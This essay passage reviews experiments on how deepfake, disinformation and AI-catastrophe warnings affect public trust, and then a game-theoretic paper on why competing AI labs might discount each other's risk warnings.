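A warning can do harm even if no earlier warning has proved false. In the summer of 2024, The Daily Beast's *Deepfakes Haven’t Destroyed Democracy—Yet* argued that the panic about deepfakes had become a bigger threat to truth than deepfakes themselves. Its examples included Republicans who relied on an unreliable detector to claim that a real phone call from Joe Biden to Kamala Harris was AI-generated. Partisans denied inconvenient facts long before 2024, so a few cases like this cannot show that the panic was to blame, but experiments can provide better evidence.

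John Ternovski, Joshua Kalla and Peter Aronow ran two experiments for *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (2022), in which they warned some participants about deepfakes before showing them political videos. The warnings made people more likely to disbelieve what they saw, including unaltered videos, and did not make them better at telling real footage from fake. A public campaign of such warnings could therefore help politicians dismiss real footage as fake, an advantage known as the liar's dividend. The experiments did not follow people long enough to show whether the suspicion lasts.

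Andreas Jungherr and Adrian Rauchfleisch found in *Negative Downstream Effects of Alarmist Disinformation Discourse* (2024) that Americans who read alarmist warnings about disinformation came to see it as a greater danger. They also became less satisfied with democracy and more willing to support tight restrictions on online speech. If disinformation is as dangerous as the warning claims, some of this response is reasonable. But the warning did not have to be accurate to have these effects, so a false alarm would have done the same harm as a true one.

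Neither experiment compares the damage from warnings with the damage from fakes, so they support only half of The Daily Beast's claim. They do suggest that warnings should identify specific videos as fake, which gives viewers something to act on. A general reminder that fakes exist mostly gives them a reason to doubt everything.

Critics also say that extinction warnings draw attention away from discrimination, lost jobs and other problems that AI already causes. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three experiments with a total of 10,800 people, they showed participants headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits, then asked how worried they were about various dangers.

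Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe without reducing their worry about present harms, which remained the greater concern. The argument that these warnings distract from present harms therefore looks wrong for ordinary readers. It may be right for legislators and newspaper editors, who have limited time and space. A senator who spends a week on superintelligence cannot spend it on biased hiring software. The experiments measured worry, which apparently isn't limited in the same way.

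All these researchers studied how people respond to a warning they have just read. To test the cry-wolf effect, they would also have had to tell participants that the warning had proved false and then give them a second one, and none of them did. Bolton and Katok's laboratory game had that structure, but its warnings had nothing to do with AI.

### When the listener is a competitor

AI companies could respond to a warning about AI more quickly than the public could. If one company found evidence that the next generation of models would be dangerous, its competitors could stop training them the same day, but they would also have good reason to suspect a trick. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), analyses this problem mathematically.

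In the model, two competing AI laboratories each have an early warning system whose results the other cannot see. Each decides whether to carry out a costly safety project and whether to show the other its evidence. A laboratory gains ground in the race if it persuades its rival to slow down, so the rival has to consider whether the evidence exaggerates the risk.

In the paper's first result, laboratories that fear losing their place in the race set too high a threshold for acting on risk, and they keep racing even when the warnings become compelling. The paper calls this a hysteresis trap, because hysteresis means that a system stays in its old state after the conditions that produced it have changed. The second result is that a laboratory that discloses only its most alarming evidence can undermine trust in everything it shares.

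This problem differs from crying wolf because it can arise even if no earlier warning was wrong. In the model, a laboratory may ignore its rival's first warning, even an honest one, because it knows what the rival stands to gain. A rival with a perfect record would still have that motive. A laboratory might also privately agree with the warning but carry on because it is afraid to stop alone.

The mathematical model shows what could happen under its assumptions, not how often it does. It leaves out employees who move between companies, governments that can order both companies to stop, and customers who would notice a disaster. But its central assumption is hard to dispute. Anthropic's critics, who had no competing AI model to protect, questioned the company's motives within days of the Mythos announcement.

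The paper concludes that a warning is most credible when the rival is close to being able to verify the evidence itself. Anthropic's claims about software flaws nearly met this condition, because outside firms could check the flaws one by one. OpenAI's reasons for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra did not, because they rested on its own tests. The condition is a problem for the most dangerous abilities, because a rival that can confirm that a model can break into a power grid probably has, or will soon have, a model that can do it too. By then, much of the time the warning was meant to provide is gone.
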